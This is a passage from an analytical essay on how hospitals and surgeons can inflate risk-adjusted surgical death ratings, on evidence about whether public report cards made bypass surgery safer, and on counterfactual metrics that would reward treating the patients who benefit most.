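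Dranove and colleagues found that bypass patients' earlier hospital costs fell, which suggests that patients were becoming healthier. The comparison is loose, since their data cover two states, slightly later years and only older people, and past spending is a crude guide to illness. Still, if patients were no sicker in 1992 than in 1989, changes in recording account for all of the rise in expected deaths. If they were healthier, recording accounts for more than half of the fall in the adjusted rate.

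This problem doesn't affect the main findings of Dranove and colleagues, who didn't use the conditions that hospitals reported for the ratings.

The state said it had checked the data that hospitals submitted. Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono (1996), in *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics*, explain that in 1989, and every year from 1992, independent auditors compared the registry with the medical records of a sample of patients at a sample of hospitals. Each time, the expected death rate calculated from the audited data did not differ significantly from the one calculated from the hospitals' data. The state also compared the registry with its list of all hospital discharges to check for missing patients.

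That is good evidence against large-scale invention, though the auditors found data from a few hospitals suspect. The gap between 1989 and 1992 is unfortunate because the first ratings came out in December 1990. A sample can also miss a moderate difference.

The 1989 audit also counts against the innocent explanation that hospitals had at first been careless about copying conditions into the registry. If they had been, the auditors should have found noticeably more illness in the medical records than in the registry that year. But doctors may have started writing more illness into the medical records themselves. Recorded illness would then have risen in both places, and auditors who took the medical records as correct would have found nothing wrong.

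### Fuller records and false records

Staff can make a patient's record fuller by adding real illnesses they would once have left out, or falsify it by adding illnesses the patient doesn't have or making real ones look worse. Both raise expected deaths and so improve the rating.

Some entries are plainly false. The Office of Health Economics (2004), a British research body, mentions that a default age of 115 was entered when a patient's details were missing, which improved the risk-adjusted score. Researchers have also described "death code creep", in which hospitals deliberately record more catastrophic diagnoses for dying patients.

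Patients can also look sicker on paper without anyone inventing a diagnosis. In 2011 Medicare raised the number of diagnosis codes it used for risk adjustment from 9 to 24, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Hospitals Excel at 'Learning for the Test'*. A patient with 15 diagnoses could then appear sicker than an identical patient the year before.

Many entries are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. For Massachusetts's first report card, three senior heart surgeons reviewed 724 patients' charts, focusing on the items that most affected expected deaths. They made 835 changes, each by unanimous vote. Some would have helped a hospital and others hurt it, so the total isn't a count of cheating, but it does show how much room there is for disagreement about items such as urgency.

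Uneven recording distorts comparisons whether or not it is deliberate. *Public reporting of hospital outcomes based on administrative data*, an article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, warns that systematic coding errors at individual hospitals can invalidate risk adjustment. American health insurers receive subsidies based on their members' recorded diagnoses. *Upcoding or Selection?* (2016) similarly argues that differences in how these insurers code affect public spending and consumers' choices, whether or not the differences come from gaming.

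False entries also hurt the hospitals that don't make them. Suppose every other hospital in the state doubles its recorded cases of kidney failure by adding patients who don't have it. When the analysts next fit the model, the average risk of a patient recorded with kidney failure falls from 4.65% to about 3.3%, because half of them are really ordinary patients. The hospitals that added false cases gain nothing in the end. But a hospital that still records only its 35 real cases now has 10.5 expected deaths instead of 10.9, and its ratio rises from 1.01 to 1.05. It then has a reason to add false cases too, to get its ratio back to where it was.

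If the added cases are real, the model distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones more accurately. A hospital with incomplete records still looks worse than it should, but it can correct that honestly by completing them.

Adjusting for more risks gives surgeons less reason to refuse sick patients, but it also gives hospitals more entries to inflate. Cutler and colleagues count roughly 40 clinical conditions in New York's registry. English hospital rankings in 2001 adjusted for far less. Britain's heart surgeons complained that the rankings included age and emergency status but left out poor heart function and repeat operations, two of the four most important risks in bypass surgery. Such rankings are harder to inflate but less fair to anyone who treats the sickest patients.

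### Software that fills in the record

Hospitals have begun to use software for some of this recording. The American College of Cardiology's *NCDR at 25* (2022) describes work with Carta Healthcare on an AI tool intended to save staff time by helping to collect and submit data for the College's heart registries.

A program that reads a patient's whole chart may also find conditions that a hurried clerk would miss. Expected deaths would then rise, and an auditor would approve the new entries because the chart supports them. Tools that draft doctors' notes could have a larger effect because they help write the chart the auditor relies on.

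Researchers could measure the software's effect by running it on the old charts of patients already in a registry. Since the patients would be the same, any increase in their expected deaths would come from the software. Without such a check, the first hospitals to buy the software could look safer than their neighbours only because their records had become more complete.

### Moving a death outside the count

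In the 1990s New York's ratings counted only deaths in hospital. A patient discharged to die at home or in a nursing home counted as a survivor. Sending a dying patient to another hospital, the problem Nightingale noticed, has the same effect. A rating programme in Cleveland dealt with this by excluding transferred patients.

Most programmes now count a death if it happens during the same hospital stay or within 30 days of the operation, according to Leivaditis and colleagues. A rule based on 30 days alone is easier to get around, because intensive care can keep a patient with fatal complications alive for weeks or months. In the example of the 500 patients, delaying one of the 11 deaths from day 29 to day 31 would lower the ratio by 9% under that rule. This is a slightly larger drop than the hospital would get by doubling its recorded cases of kidney failure.

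Normand and Shahian recommend following patients for at least 30 days, and preferably longer, for this reason. They describe how a hospital could benefit if a patient dies after the counting period ends, but give no figures on how often doctors deliberately delay deaths. A sign of deliberate delay would be a dip in deaths just before day 30 and a jump just after, in places that publish 30-day deaths but not elsewhere.

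How deaths are counted can change the death rate even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. When researchers compared two Massachusetts databases, the death rate for the same group of bypass patients was 2.21% in one and 2.03% in the other because the databases counted deaths differently.

Moving dying patients elsewhere can't explain the fall in mortality that Dranove and colleagues found among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania. They counted every death within a year of surgery, wherever it happened, and took the dates of death from government records instead of hospital reports.

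### Moving the operation into another category

Report cards usually rate bypass surgery on its own and leave out operations that combine it with another procedure. Normand and Shahian describe how a surgeon who expects a bad result could keep the case off the report card by also closing a patent foramen ovale, a small opening that some people have between the upper chambers of the heart. Closing it is a minor addition that hardly changes the risk, but it can turn the operation into "bypass plus other".

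Moving a patient out of the reported category improves the hospital's ratio of deaths to expected deaths if the surgeon knows that the patient's real risk is higher than the recorded risk. Suppose a hospital has 11 deaths and 11 expected deaths. Five of its patients have a recorded risk of 5%, but their surgeons can see that the real risk is about 40%. Moving these five out of the category removes two deaths on average and only 0.25 expected deaths, so the ratio falls from 1.00 to 0.84. Refusing to operate on these patients would have had the same effect on the ratio, but all five had their operations.

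An audit of the reported bypass cases wouldn't catch this, because it wouldn't review the charts of patients left out of that group. Massachusetts decided in advance that a bypass with this kind of closure would still count as a plain bypass, and its panel of surgeons checked the cases that hospitals had coded as "bypass plus other".

Routine discharge data can also contain the opposite mistake, with real combined operations misclassified as plain bypasses. This affects the figures most at large hospitals that do many combined operations.

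### Recording patients as palliative

English hospitals have had a similar dispute over patients who receive palliative care, which aims at comfort instead of cure. The hospital standardised mortality ratio compares a hospital's deaths with the number expected across a wide range of illnesses. It adjusts for whether a patient's record includes palliative care, so a hospital that records more of it has more expected deaths.

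Suppose a hospital has 1,100 deaths against 1,000 expected. If it adds a palliative code to 200 patients and this raises their average expected risk from 30% to 80%, expected deaths rise by 100 and the ratio drops from 1.10 to 1.00. The hospital may simply be correcting incomplete records by coding care that it was already giving. It may also have added the code to patients who came in for treatment and began to die only after it went wrong. Critics suspected some hospitals of using the code to improve their ratios.

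The NHS's own summary measure, introduced in 2011, does not adjust for palliative care, so coding patients as palliative can't improve a hospital's result. But a hospital that cares for many dying patients can appear dangerous, as the hospice did in the American figures of the 1980s.

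## Did publication also make surgery safer?

Bypass surgery became safer in New York after the state began to measure and publish death rates, and healthier patients and fuller records probably don't explain all of the improvement. But surgery also became safer in places that didn't publish death rates, so it is hard to tell what publication added.

The best-known case for the programme is *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, by Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues (1994). They believed the programme played a significant part in the 41% fall in the state's risk-adjusted bypass death rate, from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. Higher recorded risk accounts for about half of that fall, but the raw death rate fell too. Actual and predicted deaths matched closely at all ten levels of severity they checked. This shows that the model fitted the patients as hospitals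 recorded them, but hospitals could still have changed how they recorded risk between the two years.

### Deaths fell without report cards too

*Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) compared New York's results with those of Massachusetts, which had no statewide report card at the time.

| | Raw death rate at start (%) | Raw death rate at end (%) | Fall in raw rate | Fall in adjusted rate |
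|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1989 to 1992 | 3.52 | 2.78 | 21% | 41% |
| Massachusetts, 1990 to 1992 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 26% | 35% |
| Massachusetts, 1990 to 1994 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 30% | 42% |

Massachusetts did about as well, though it started from a higher death rate and so had more room to improve. Recorded risk rose there too. The figures imply that the expected death rate was about 15% higher in 1992 than in 1990, in a state where no surgeon had a published rating to protect. Some of the rise in New York's recorded risk might therefore have happened anyway. (Ghali and colleagues used routine discharge records, which hospitals also had financial reasons to fill in more fully.)

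Surgeons in northern New England improved without publicity. *A Regional Intervention to Improve the Hospital Mortality* (1996) covers all 23 heart surgeons in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont, who received data on their results, trained in quality improvement and visited other hospitals. Deaths fell by 24%, and the region tied with New York for the lowest bypass death rate in the country, according to Relias Media's *Cutting bypass variation, collaborative saves lives*.

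New York's surgeons got feedback and publicity together, so these comparisons can't separate their effects. Ontario introduced them one at a time. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016) summarises a study of the province by Guru and colleagues. The risk-adjusted bypass death rate fell by 29% once hospitals began to receive confidential reports, and deaths in hospital fell faster than in the rest of Canada. When the reports became public in 1999, the rate didn't fall any further. Hospitals may already have made the easiest improvements by then, but the result is still evidence against publicity being the main reason death rates fall.

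Other comparisons are more favourable to New York. In Medicare data for 1987 to 1992, Peterson and colleagues found that deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationally. After risk adjustment, the rate fell by 10.3% a year in New York and 5.8% a year elsewhere, which compounds over five years to 42% and 26%. Normand and Shahian point out that only northern New England matched New York for both improvement and a low death rate. But Peterson's data stop in 1992, and according to California Healthline's *Cardiac Care*, the researchers warned that surgeons might have changed their practice since then.

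*Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* covers Medicare patients from 1994 to 1999. The odds of dying after a bypass were 34% lower in New York than in the rest of the country, and 21% lower in Pennsylvania. A steady gap could be a lasting result of better care, but it could also come from operating on healthier patients or from differences that existed before the ratings. The change in death rates over time is more informative. It was about the same in every region except New Jersey, where the rate fell significantly and which was the only region to start its programme in those years. That is decent evidence that such a programme lowers death rates, although it comes from a single state.

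A low death rate in a state that publishes ratings is weak evidence that publication made surgery safer, because the rate may already have been low. In Massachusetts it was 2.19% in 2002, two years before the state's first official report card and similar to New York's 2.15% in 1998. Newswise's *Mandatory public reporting of coronary artery bypass grafting* (2018) said that mandatory reporting in Massachusetts was associated with better outcomes than the national ones, but some of that advantage probably existed before the first report card.

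### Weak hospitals that improved

The biggest improvements in New York came at the worst hospitals. Hannan and colleagues sorted hospitals into three groups by their initial results. The adjusted death rate fell from 7.12% to 2.77% in the worst group, from 4.24% to 2.51% in the middle group and from 2.72% to 2.19% in the best.

Some of this is luck, because a hospital that had an unusually bad year in 1989 would land in the worst group and then improve without changing anything. But luck should also have pushed the best group's death rate up, and that rate fell. The number of operations in each group hardly changed, so the improvement didn't come just from patients leaving the worst hospitals.

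Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, describes one large community teaching hospital in New York that already collected detailed data and reviewed its cases. From the state's figures, the staff learned that their patients were less ill than they had believed, so the hospital's results were worse than its raw death rate suggested. They analysed their cases and changed their practice, and the adjusted death rate fell. Chassin (2002), in *Achieving and Sustaining Improved Quality*, argues that the data prompted many hospitals to improve their surgery programmes and that deaths fell substantially as a result. He had overseen the state's reporting programme for a time as health commissioner, so he knew it well but may have been inclined to judge it favourably.

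The surgeons in northern New England found that one complication, in which the heart pumps too weakly after the operation, explained 80% of the variation in deaths between surgeons. Most of the patients who died of it had gone into surgery with normally pumping hearts, so the group began looking for steps in the operation that failed to protect the heart muscle. A surgeon could learn from a death rate that something was wrong, but the group had to compare how their patients had died to find this problem.

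### Surgeons who stopped and patients who went elsewhere

The average death rate also falls if the weakest surgeons give up bypass surgery. *The Decline in Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery Mortality* (Hannan, Kumar, Chassin and colleagues, 1995) found that 27 New York surgeons who did few operations and had high death rates stopped performing bypasses or left the state.

A rough calculation suggests that the departure of the 27 surgeons could account for about a quarter of the fall in the state's adjusted death rate between 1989 and 1992. Suppose each had done 50 operations a year, a high estimate for a low-volume surgeon, with an adjusted death rate twice the state's. Together they would have performed about 9% of the state's operations, and their departure would have cut the state's adjusted rate from 4.17% to about 3.8%.

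Departures continued after the early years. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* (Jha and Epstein, 2006) found that surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each release. In Kolstad's data from Pennsylvania, 63% of the fifth of surgeons with the worst results in 1995 had gone by 2000, but so had 46% of the fifth with the best results, compared with 16% to 34% of those in the middle. Surgeons who do very few operations tend to have either very high or very low death rates by luck, so many of those who left may have done so because their practices were small rather than because of their published results.

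Patients could have gained by using the ratings. According to Jha and Epstein, those who picked a top performer from New York's latest report had an adjusted death rate of 1.59%, against 2.78% for those who picked from the bottom quarter. The ratings evidently reflected more than luck and helped predict future results. Yet a provider's performance was unrelated to later changes in its market share. Jha saw "no real evidence" that patients used the ratings to pick a better hospital (Commonwealth Fund, *Patients may be making fatal mistake ignoring bypass ratings*).

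Other researchers did find patients moving. Cutler and his colleagues found that badly rated New York hospitals lost low-risk patients, though well-rated hospitals didn't gain significantly. In *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences?* (2010), Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues looked for the same effect among about 114,000 bypass patients in Pennsylvania from 1998 to early 2006. They compared each surgeon's caseload after a bad rating with that surgeon's caseload at other times, which removes lasting differences between surgeons, such as a long-established reputation. The table gives the change in operations per quarter after a rating of higher-than-expected deaths, with standard errors in brackets.

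| | All patients | Less severe | More severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change for a surgeon | −4.76 (1.41) | −3.15 (0.85) | −1.53 (0.68) |
| Surgeons' average caseload | 21.9 | 13.0 | 8.7 |
| Change for a hospital | −5.60 (5.25) | −4.48 (3.54) | −1.20 (2.08) |
| Hospitals' average caseload | 76.5 | 45.5 | 30.3 |

A bad rating reduced the number of operations a surgeon performed by about a fifth, and the reduction lasted for years. The estimated effect on hospitals is too uncertain to support a conclusion. In a separate model of how patients ended up with their surgeons, a bad rating reduced a surgeon's chance of getting a patient about as much as having 17 fewer years of experience did.

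Wang and colleagues can't tell whether patients, cardiologists, hospital managers or the surgeons themselves caused the drop. If badly rated surgeons had mainly been refusing dangerous cases, their number of severe patients should have fallen most, but their number of less severe patients fell by a larger proportion. The evidence is also limited, because no more than 13 surgeons had a bad rating in any one report.

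The direct effect of steering patients away from badly rated surgeons must have been tiny. Only about 4% of Pennsylvania's bypass patients had a badly rated surgeon. If 1% of the state's patients switched surgeons because of bad ratings, and switching cut each one's risk of death by two percentage points, the statewide death rate would fall by 0.02 percentage points. The effect could be much larger if the prospect of losing patients pushes surgeons to improve.

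### Surgeons who learned how they compared

Kolstad tried to measure that push and to separate it from a surgeon's wish to do the job well. In a simplified version of his model, the surgeon chooses a level of quality q to make this as large as possible:

f·n(q) − c(n, q) + v(q − r)

Here f is the fee for an operation, which the surgeon can't change, and n is the number of patients, which rises with quality if patients can see it. c is the cost of treating them at that quality. The last term is the satisfaction of doing well compared with other surgeons, whose quality is r. The surgeon keeps improving until the extra income and satisfaction from a little more quality no longer cover the extra cost.

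Publication can strengthen both the financial and the non-financial motives to improve. Patients who can see which surgeons are better may choose them more often. Surgeons who can't compare their results with others' can't tell an improvement from luck, so they get little satisfaction from it. Published figures let them make that comparison. Kolstad calls every motive other than income "intrinsic", including the wish to rank well, so his results don't separate conscience from embarrassment about a poor ranking.

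He compared Pennsylvania surgeons' results in 1994–95 with their results in 2000. In May 1998, the state released a report card based on the 1994–95 operations, and he treats that report card as the first to be widely available.

To measure the profit motive, Kolstad estimated how patients chose among the surgeons in their region. His model included distance, the surgeon's recent death rate and official rating, and whether the surgeon usually treated patients that sick, which was a proxy for a cardiologist's advice. After the 1998 release, patients avoided surgeons with high death rates more than before. He then calculated how many patients each surgeon would get under the old and new preferences. With a typical caseload of about 30 a quarter, the surgeons who lost patients would lose 1.3 a quarter on average, and the others would gain 2.5. At a profit of $6,900 per operation, shared between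 surgeon and hospital, the average loss would be about $35,000 a year and the average gain $69,000.

To measure the intrinsic motive, he needed information that affected surgeons but not their income, so he used the gap between each surgeon's adjusted and raw death rates. He assumed that surgeons knew how many of their patients had died, but not how ill those patients were by the state's standards. A surgeon with a raw rate of 3% and an adjusted rate of 4% would learn that their patients had been healthier than average and their results worse than they had thought. The size of this gap was almost unrelated to later changes in a surgeon's caseload, so if surgeons with a larger gap improved more, money is an unlikely explanation.

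Surgeons who got bad news improved more. Compared with surgeons who learned nothing new, those who learned that they were much worse than they had thought cut their adjusted death rate by an extra 0.92 percentage points (0.34), and those who learned that they were slightly worse cut theirs by an extra 0.68 points (0.29). Good news had no clear effect once Kolstad allowed for each surgeon's starting rate. Surgeons also improved more if they were further behind the best surgeon at their own hospital.

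He then used the model to predict the average improvement with each motive switched on or off.

| Motives at work | Predicted fall in adjusted death rate (points) | Fall due to the report card (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.07 | |
| Profit only | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Intrinsic only | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The actual fall in these surgeons' death rate was 0.72 percentage points, from a starting rate of 3.42%. The profit motive accounts for a reduction in deaths of about 3%, and the intrinsic motive for 13%. Surgeons who improved didn't attract more patients in 2003, which makes it less likely that they improved to raise their future income.

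### Could Kolstad's surgeons have been choosing their patients?

Surgeons who learned that they were much worse than they had thought seem to have been selecting patients. Kolstad checked for this using characteristics that Pennsylvania recorded but left out of its risk adjustment: diabetes, race and disease of the heart muscle. Avoiding patients with these characteristics would not lower a surgeon's expected death rate. Among the surgeons who got this bad news, the share of patients with at least one of the characteristics fell by 3.7 or 8.2 percentage points relative to surgeons who got no news, depending on the version of the analysis. The share had been about 31% for surgeons in general.

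Avoiding high-risk patients can't have improved surgeons' death rates much. The most dangerous of the three characteristics, disease of the heart muscle, raised the risk of death by only 0.6 percentage points. If 8% of a surgeon's patients had the disease and were replaced by patients without it, the surgeon's death rate would fall by about 0.05 points, or 5% of the improvement.

That result is useful, but it doesn't rule out selection. The state had left these characteristics out because they predicted death poorly, so avoiding patients who had them couldn't explain a large improvement. As with the invented diabetics, a surgeon improves his rating by refusing patients whose extra risk isn't recorded at all. To produce the whole 0.92-point improvement this way, a surgeon doing 120 operations a year would have to refuse about seven patients a year whose true risk was 15 points above the model's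 prediction. That seems too many to be the full explanation, though a few such refusals could have contributed. Kolstad also acknowledges that his test compares surgeons with one another, so it would not detect a shift towards healthier patients among all surgeons.

Luck is a more serious problem. Kolstad had about 240 operations per surgeon before the report and 160 after it. At a true death rate of 3%, the change between two such periods has a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points from luck alone, though Kolstad expected this error to be small compared with the effects he was measuring. Luck also distorts his measure of news. A surgeon who has healthy patients but an unlucky spell will seem to receive very bad news and then improve. Adjusting for surgeons' starting death rates shrank the estimate for the worst-news group from 2.67 points to 0.92. Kolstad got similar results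 when he adjusted for them in other ways, but some of the remaining 0.92 may still be luck.

The 1998 release may also have told surgeons little that was new. Pennsylvania had been sending report cards to hospitals and surgeons since 1992, and most of its surgeons told Schneider and Epstein in 1995 that they had become less willing to take severely ill patients. The prediction of only 0.07 points of improvement without report cards also looks low for a period when bypass surgery was getting safer nationally. If the 1998 release had such a large effect, survival among Pennsylvania's older patients should have started to improve relative to other states. It hadn't by 1999, though that left surgeons little time to respond.

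Kolstad's evidence still fits well with Ontario and northern New England, where surgeons improved after receiving information that the public didn't see.

### What reviewers have concluded

Campanella and colleagues found 27 studies of public reporting, most of them American. Fourteen were favourable, nine found no significant effect, three were mixed and one, by Dranove and colleagues, was negative. When the ten studies with enough data on deaths were combined, the risk of death was 15% lower with public reporting (95% interval 8% to 21%).

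That 15% is hard to interpret. Chance explains only about 1% of the variation between the ten results, so the studies were not estimating one common effect. The reviewers rated the evidence as low quality and warned that in before-and-after studies, the effects of better technology may be mistaken for effects of publication. The pooled reduction was 15% in those studies and 9% in studies that compared different places over the same years.

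The count of favourable studies overstates the agreement. Five of the fourteen favourable studies concern New York's bypass programme, and the entry for a study of a single hospital repeats the statewide figures from Hannan and colleagues. The Ontario study counts as favourable even though the death rate stopped falling when publication began. Ghali and colleagues' comparison with Massachusetts isn't among the 27.

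Two other programmes in the review show how much a comparison group matters. Deaths from several conditions fell in Cleveland after a local scheme began to publish hospitals' death rates, but Clough and colleagues couldn't distinguish this decline from the one in the rest of Ohio. The heart attack death rate fell by 0.6 percentage points between 2004 and 2006, after Medicare launched a website comparing hospitals. But after allowing for existing trends, Ryan and colleagues found no effect on deaths from heart attacks or pneumonia, and a modest reduction in deaths from heart failure.

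The newest review, by Leivaditis and colleagues, similarly finds modest improvements in some outcomes of heart and chest surgery, along with a tendency to avoid high-risk patients. It includes no pooled estimate or formal assessment of bias, so it doesn't help much in estimating the size of either effect.

### Does this contradict Dranove and his colleagues?

The evidence that surgery became safer mostly doesn't conflict with the evidence that publication did harm. Dranove and colleagues also found that deaths among bypass patients fell in New York and Pennsylvania. Their evidence of harm comes from heart attack patients, most of whom never had a bypass. Hannan's and Kolstad's data don't include anyone a surgeon turned down.

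The studies also cover different periods, as Dranove and his colleagues' data end in 1994, when Kolstad's begin. If Pennsylvania's surgeons started favouring healthier patients when publication began and continued to do so, Kolstad's "before" and "after" figures would both include that change, and comparing them would not reveal it. Early harm followed by later improvement is quite plausible, since refusing patients is quicker than getting better at surgery.

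Researchers disagree about why bypass deaths fell in New York in the early 1990s. Hannan and colleagues attribute the fall to better surgery, while Dranove and colleagues attribute it to healthier patients. The evidence on how ill the patients were doesn't settle the question.

If both the early harm and the later improvement were real, they may have been similar in size. Kolstad's estimate of 0.57 percentage points, applied to the 19,594 operations in his Pennsylvania data for 2000, implies about 110 fewer deaths a year in that state. The central estimate from Dranove and his colleagues implies about 145 more deaths a year among elderly heart attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania together, though it is statistically compatible with no extra deaths. These figures leave out any improvement among New York surgeons and any harm to younger patients whom surgeons refused. Nobody has followed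 both groups of patients over the same years, so we can't tell which effect was larger.

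## Which measure would reward the right operations?

A measure that rewards the right operations has to compare each patient's result with what would have happened without surgery, and add up the differences instead of averaging them. Serena Wang, Stephen Bates and colleagues reached that conclusion in *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (2023) by modelling the problem that Dranove and colleagues had found in heart surgery. (Serena Wang is not the Wang who studied Pennsylvania's surgeons, and the conference version of her paper is titled *On Counterfactual Metrics for Social Welfare* (2024).) Nobody can observe what would have happened without surgery, so the measure is only as accurate as the estimate of it.

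### Welfare, regret and three rewards

In the model, the principal is an agency that sets a reward, and the agent is a provider who decides which patients to treat. Each patient has two possible outcomes, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it, and only one of them ever happens. For survival, the outcome is 1 if the patient lives and 0 if the patient dies. Write μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) for the average treated and untreated outcomes of patients with characteristics x. The treatment effect is the difference:

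τ(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)

A treatment policy π is 1 for the patients the provider treats and 0 for the rest. Average welfare, taken over everyone who might need treatment, is

W(π) = E[μ₀(x)] + E[π(x)τ(x)]

The first term is how patients would do if nobody got treatment, which the provider can't change. The second is what treatment adds. The best policy, π*, therefore treats everyone with a positive treatment effect and nobody else. Regret is the welfare lost compared with that policy:

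R(π) = W(π*) − W(π)

Welfare here means health alone, and the cost of treatment comes in later.

| Reward | Formula | Whom the provider treats |
|---|---|---|
| Average treated outcome | E[πμ₁] / E[π] | Only those most likely to do well after treatment |
| Average effect on the treated | E[πτ] / E[π] | Only those whom treatment helps most |
| Total treatment effect | E[πτ] | Everyone whom treatment helps |

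A surgical death rate is one minus the average treated outcome, where the outcome is survival. An average can't exceed its highest value, so a provider who wants the best average treats only the type of patient with the highest μ₁. Treating anyone else lowers the average, even if surgery would save them. The measure doesn't include μ₀, so the provider makes the same choice whether or not the patients it selects need treatment.

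Wang, Bates and colleagues describe the regret under this reward as unbounded, which is literally true only if untreated outcomes are unbounded too. When the outcome is survival, regret can't exceed one life per patient, but it can come close. Suppose 1% of patients survive 99.9% of the time with or without surgery, while the other 99% survive 99.8% of the time with surgery and almost never without it. A provider judged on the average treated outcome would operate only on the 1%, and nearly everyone else would die.

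The average effect on the treated takes account of μ₀, but it is still an average, so a provider maximising it treats only the patients with the largest effect. As long as treatment helps somebody, this provider harms no one, and each patient passed over loses at most that largest effect. If surgery never raises a patient's chance of survival by more than 25 percentage points, regret stays below 25 points per patient. Regret has no such limit under the average treated outcome, because a provider maximising that measure may also operate on people who would have done much better without surgery.

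The total treatment effect is the second term of the welfare formula, so any policy change that raises this reward raises welfare by the same amount. The provider's best policy is therefore also best for patients, and regret is zero. Each patient counts separately, so accepting someone with a 25% risk of dying in surgery adds to the reward if their risk without surgery is higher, however healthy the provider's other patients are.

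To calculate this reward, the agency doesn't need a model of how patients fare after surgery. It can take the actual outcomes of the treated patients and subtract an estimate, m(x), of how such patients would have fared untreated:

reward = sum over treated patients of (Y − m(x))

If m(x) is right on average for each type of patient that the provider can tell apart, the expected reward equals the total treatment effect. The measure also rewards surgical skill, since every extra survivor adds one to the sum.

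### Four groups of patients

An invented example shows how much the three rewards can differ. A surgeon has 400 candidates for an operation, 100 in each of four groups.

| Group | Survive without surgery (%) | Survive with surgery (%) | Lives saved by operating on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthiest | 99.5 | 98.5 | −1 |
| Mild | 97 | 98 | 1 |
| Serious | 85 | 95 | 10 |
| Gravest | 50 | 75 | 25 |

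The next table gives the policy that each reward leads to, along with the two simplest policies for comparison.

| Reward or policy | Groups treated | Death rate in surgery (%) | Lives saved | Deaths among all 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treated outcome | Healthiest | 1.5 | −1 | 69.5 |
| Average effect on the treated | Gravest | 25.0 | 25 | 43.5 |
| Total treatment effect | Mild, serious, gravest | 10.7 | 36 | 32.5 |
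| Operate on nobody | None | – | 0 | 68.5 |
| Operate on everybody | All four | 8.4 | 35 | 33.5 |

The surgeon with the 1.5% death rate would rank first in any league table based on death rates, yet the patients would have been slightly better off with no surgeon at the hospital. The best policy has a death rate seven times as high as this surgeon's.

Rewarding the average effect on the treated saves 25 lives, 11 fewer than the best policy. Operating on the serious group as well would save 10 more lives, but the surgeon turns these patients down because treating them would cut the average effect from 25 points to 17.5. Operating on everybody would save 35 lives, only one fewer than the best policy.

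### What perfect risk adjustment leaves out

In a risk-adjusted rating, the expected result for each type of patient comes from other operations. It is the average treated outcome across all surgeons, which can be written μ̄₁(x). Using survival and a difference instead of a ratio, surgeon j's adjusted score is

E[π(x)(μ₁ʲ(x) − μ̄₁(x))] / E[π(x)]

*Doubly Robust Nonparametric Efficient Estimation for Provider Evaluation* (2024), a paper on statistical methods for comparing providers, also defines the missing outcome as what would have happened if a different provider had treated the patient. The definition does not include what would have happened if nobody had.

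For a surgeon of exactly average skill, μ₁ʲ equals μ̄₁ for every type of patient, so the score is zero under any policy. In the example, such a surgeon has 1.5 deaths and 1.5 expected deaths when operating only on the healthiest group, and 32 of each under the best policy. The observed-to-expected ratio is 1 either way, although 37 more people die under the first policy. Summing the differences instead of averaging them wouldn't help, because they are all zero.

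Fong (2007), in *Evaluating Skilled Experts*, accepts that perfect risk adjustment could in theory remove the incentive to select patients. This is true for the average surgeon, whose score would no longer depend on whom they treat. That would be an improvement, because they would be free to do what is best for the patient instead of having a reason to refuse the sick. But the score wouldn't encourage good decisions either, so a fee for each operation or a dislike of difficult cases could easily influence whom they operate on.

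Surgeons who aren't average can still improve their ratio of actual to expected deaths by choosing their patients. Suppose a surgeon loses 1.0 per 100 of the healthiest patients, instead of the average 1.5, and is average with everyone else. Operating only on the healthiest gives this surgeon a ratio of 0.67, the lowest they can get. But only 0.5 per 100 of these patients would have died without surgery, so the surgeon gets an outstanding rating even though operating causes one extra death per 200 patients. Even perfect risk adjustment therefore rewards surgeons for choosing the patients with whom they most outperform their colleagues, even when other patients would gain more from surgery.

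The fix is to change the baseline, replacing expected deaths with surgery by expected deaths without it.

### Ranking hospitals that see different patients

The total treatment effect works as a reward for each provider separately, but it is a poor way to rank providers against each other. A hospital that sees twice as many patients can save twice as many lives without being any better, and a hospital that sees sicker patients has more lives to save.

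Suppose two invented hospitals, County and City, each have 400 candidates for surgery, with the survival figures from the four-group example. County sees 250 patients from the healthiest group, 100 mild cases, 40 serious and 10 from the gravest group, and follows the best policy. City sees 10 from the healthiest group, 40 mild cases, 100 serious and 250 from the gravest group, and operates only on the gravest. City saves 62.5 lives and County saves 7.5, even though City turns away patients it should treat.

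For public rankings, Wang, Bates and colleagues reweight each provider's patients so that all providers are compared on the same mix. If P(x) is the share of type x in a common reference population and Pₕ(x) is its share at hospital h, each patient of that type at the hospital gets the weight

P(x) / Pₕ(x)

When the reference population has equal numbers in the four groups, County's result becomes 36 lives per 400 patients and City's becomes 25, so the hospital that makes better decisions scores higher. Both results now refer to the same population, which addresses the problem behind the STS warning against directly comparing two hospitals' adjusted rates.

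Reweighting makes the measure depend more on luck, because each of County's ten gravest patients now counts as ten people. If all ten have surgery, the number who survive has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which becomes almost 14 after reweighting. That is more than the gap of 11 between the two hospitals. If County had no patients in this group, reweighting could not show how it would treat them.

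Reweighting also requires a record of every candidate for surgery, including those the hospital refused. If the hospital decides who counts as a candidate, it can change its own weights.

### When the surgeon knows more than the agency

The zero-regret result holds only if the agency's estimate of untreated outcomes uses everything relevant that the surgeon knows. If the record omits part of a patient's severity, surgeons again have a reason to refuse patients, though in a new form.

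Suppose the agency can't tell the four groups apart. Its best estimate of survival without surgery is then the average over all 400 patients, 82.9%. A surgeon who can tell the groups apart will operate on anyone whose chance of surviving surgery is above 82.9%, which includes the healthiest group (98.5%) but not the sickest (75%). The agency credits this surgeon with saving about 43 lives, but the true number is 10. The best policy saves 36 lives but would have earned credit for only 19.

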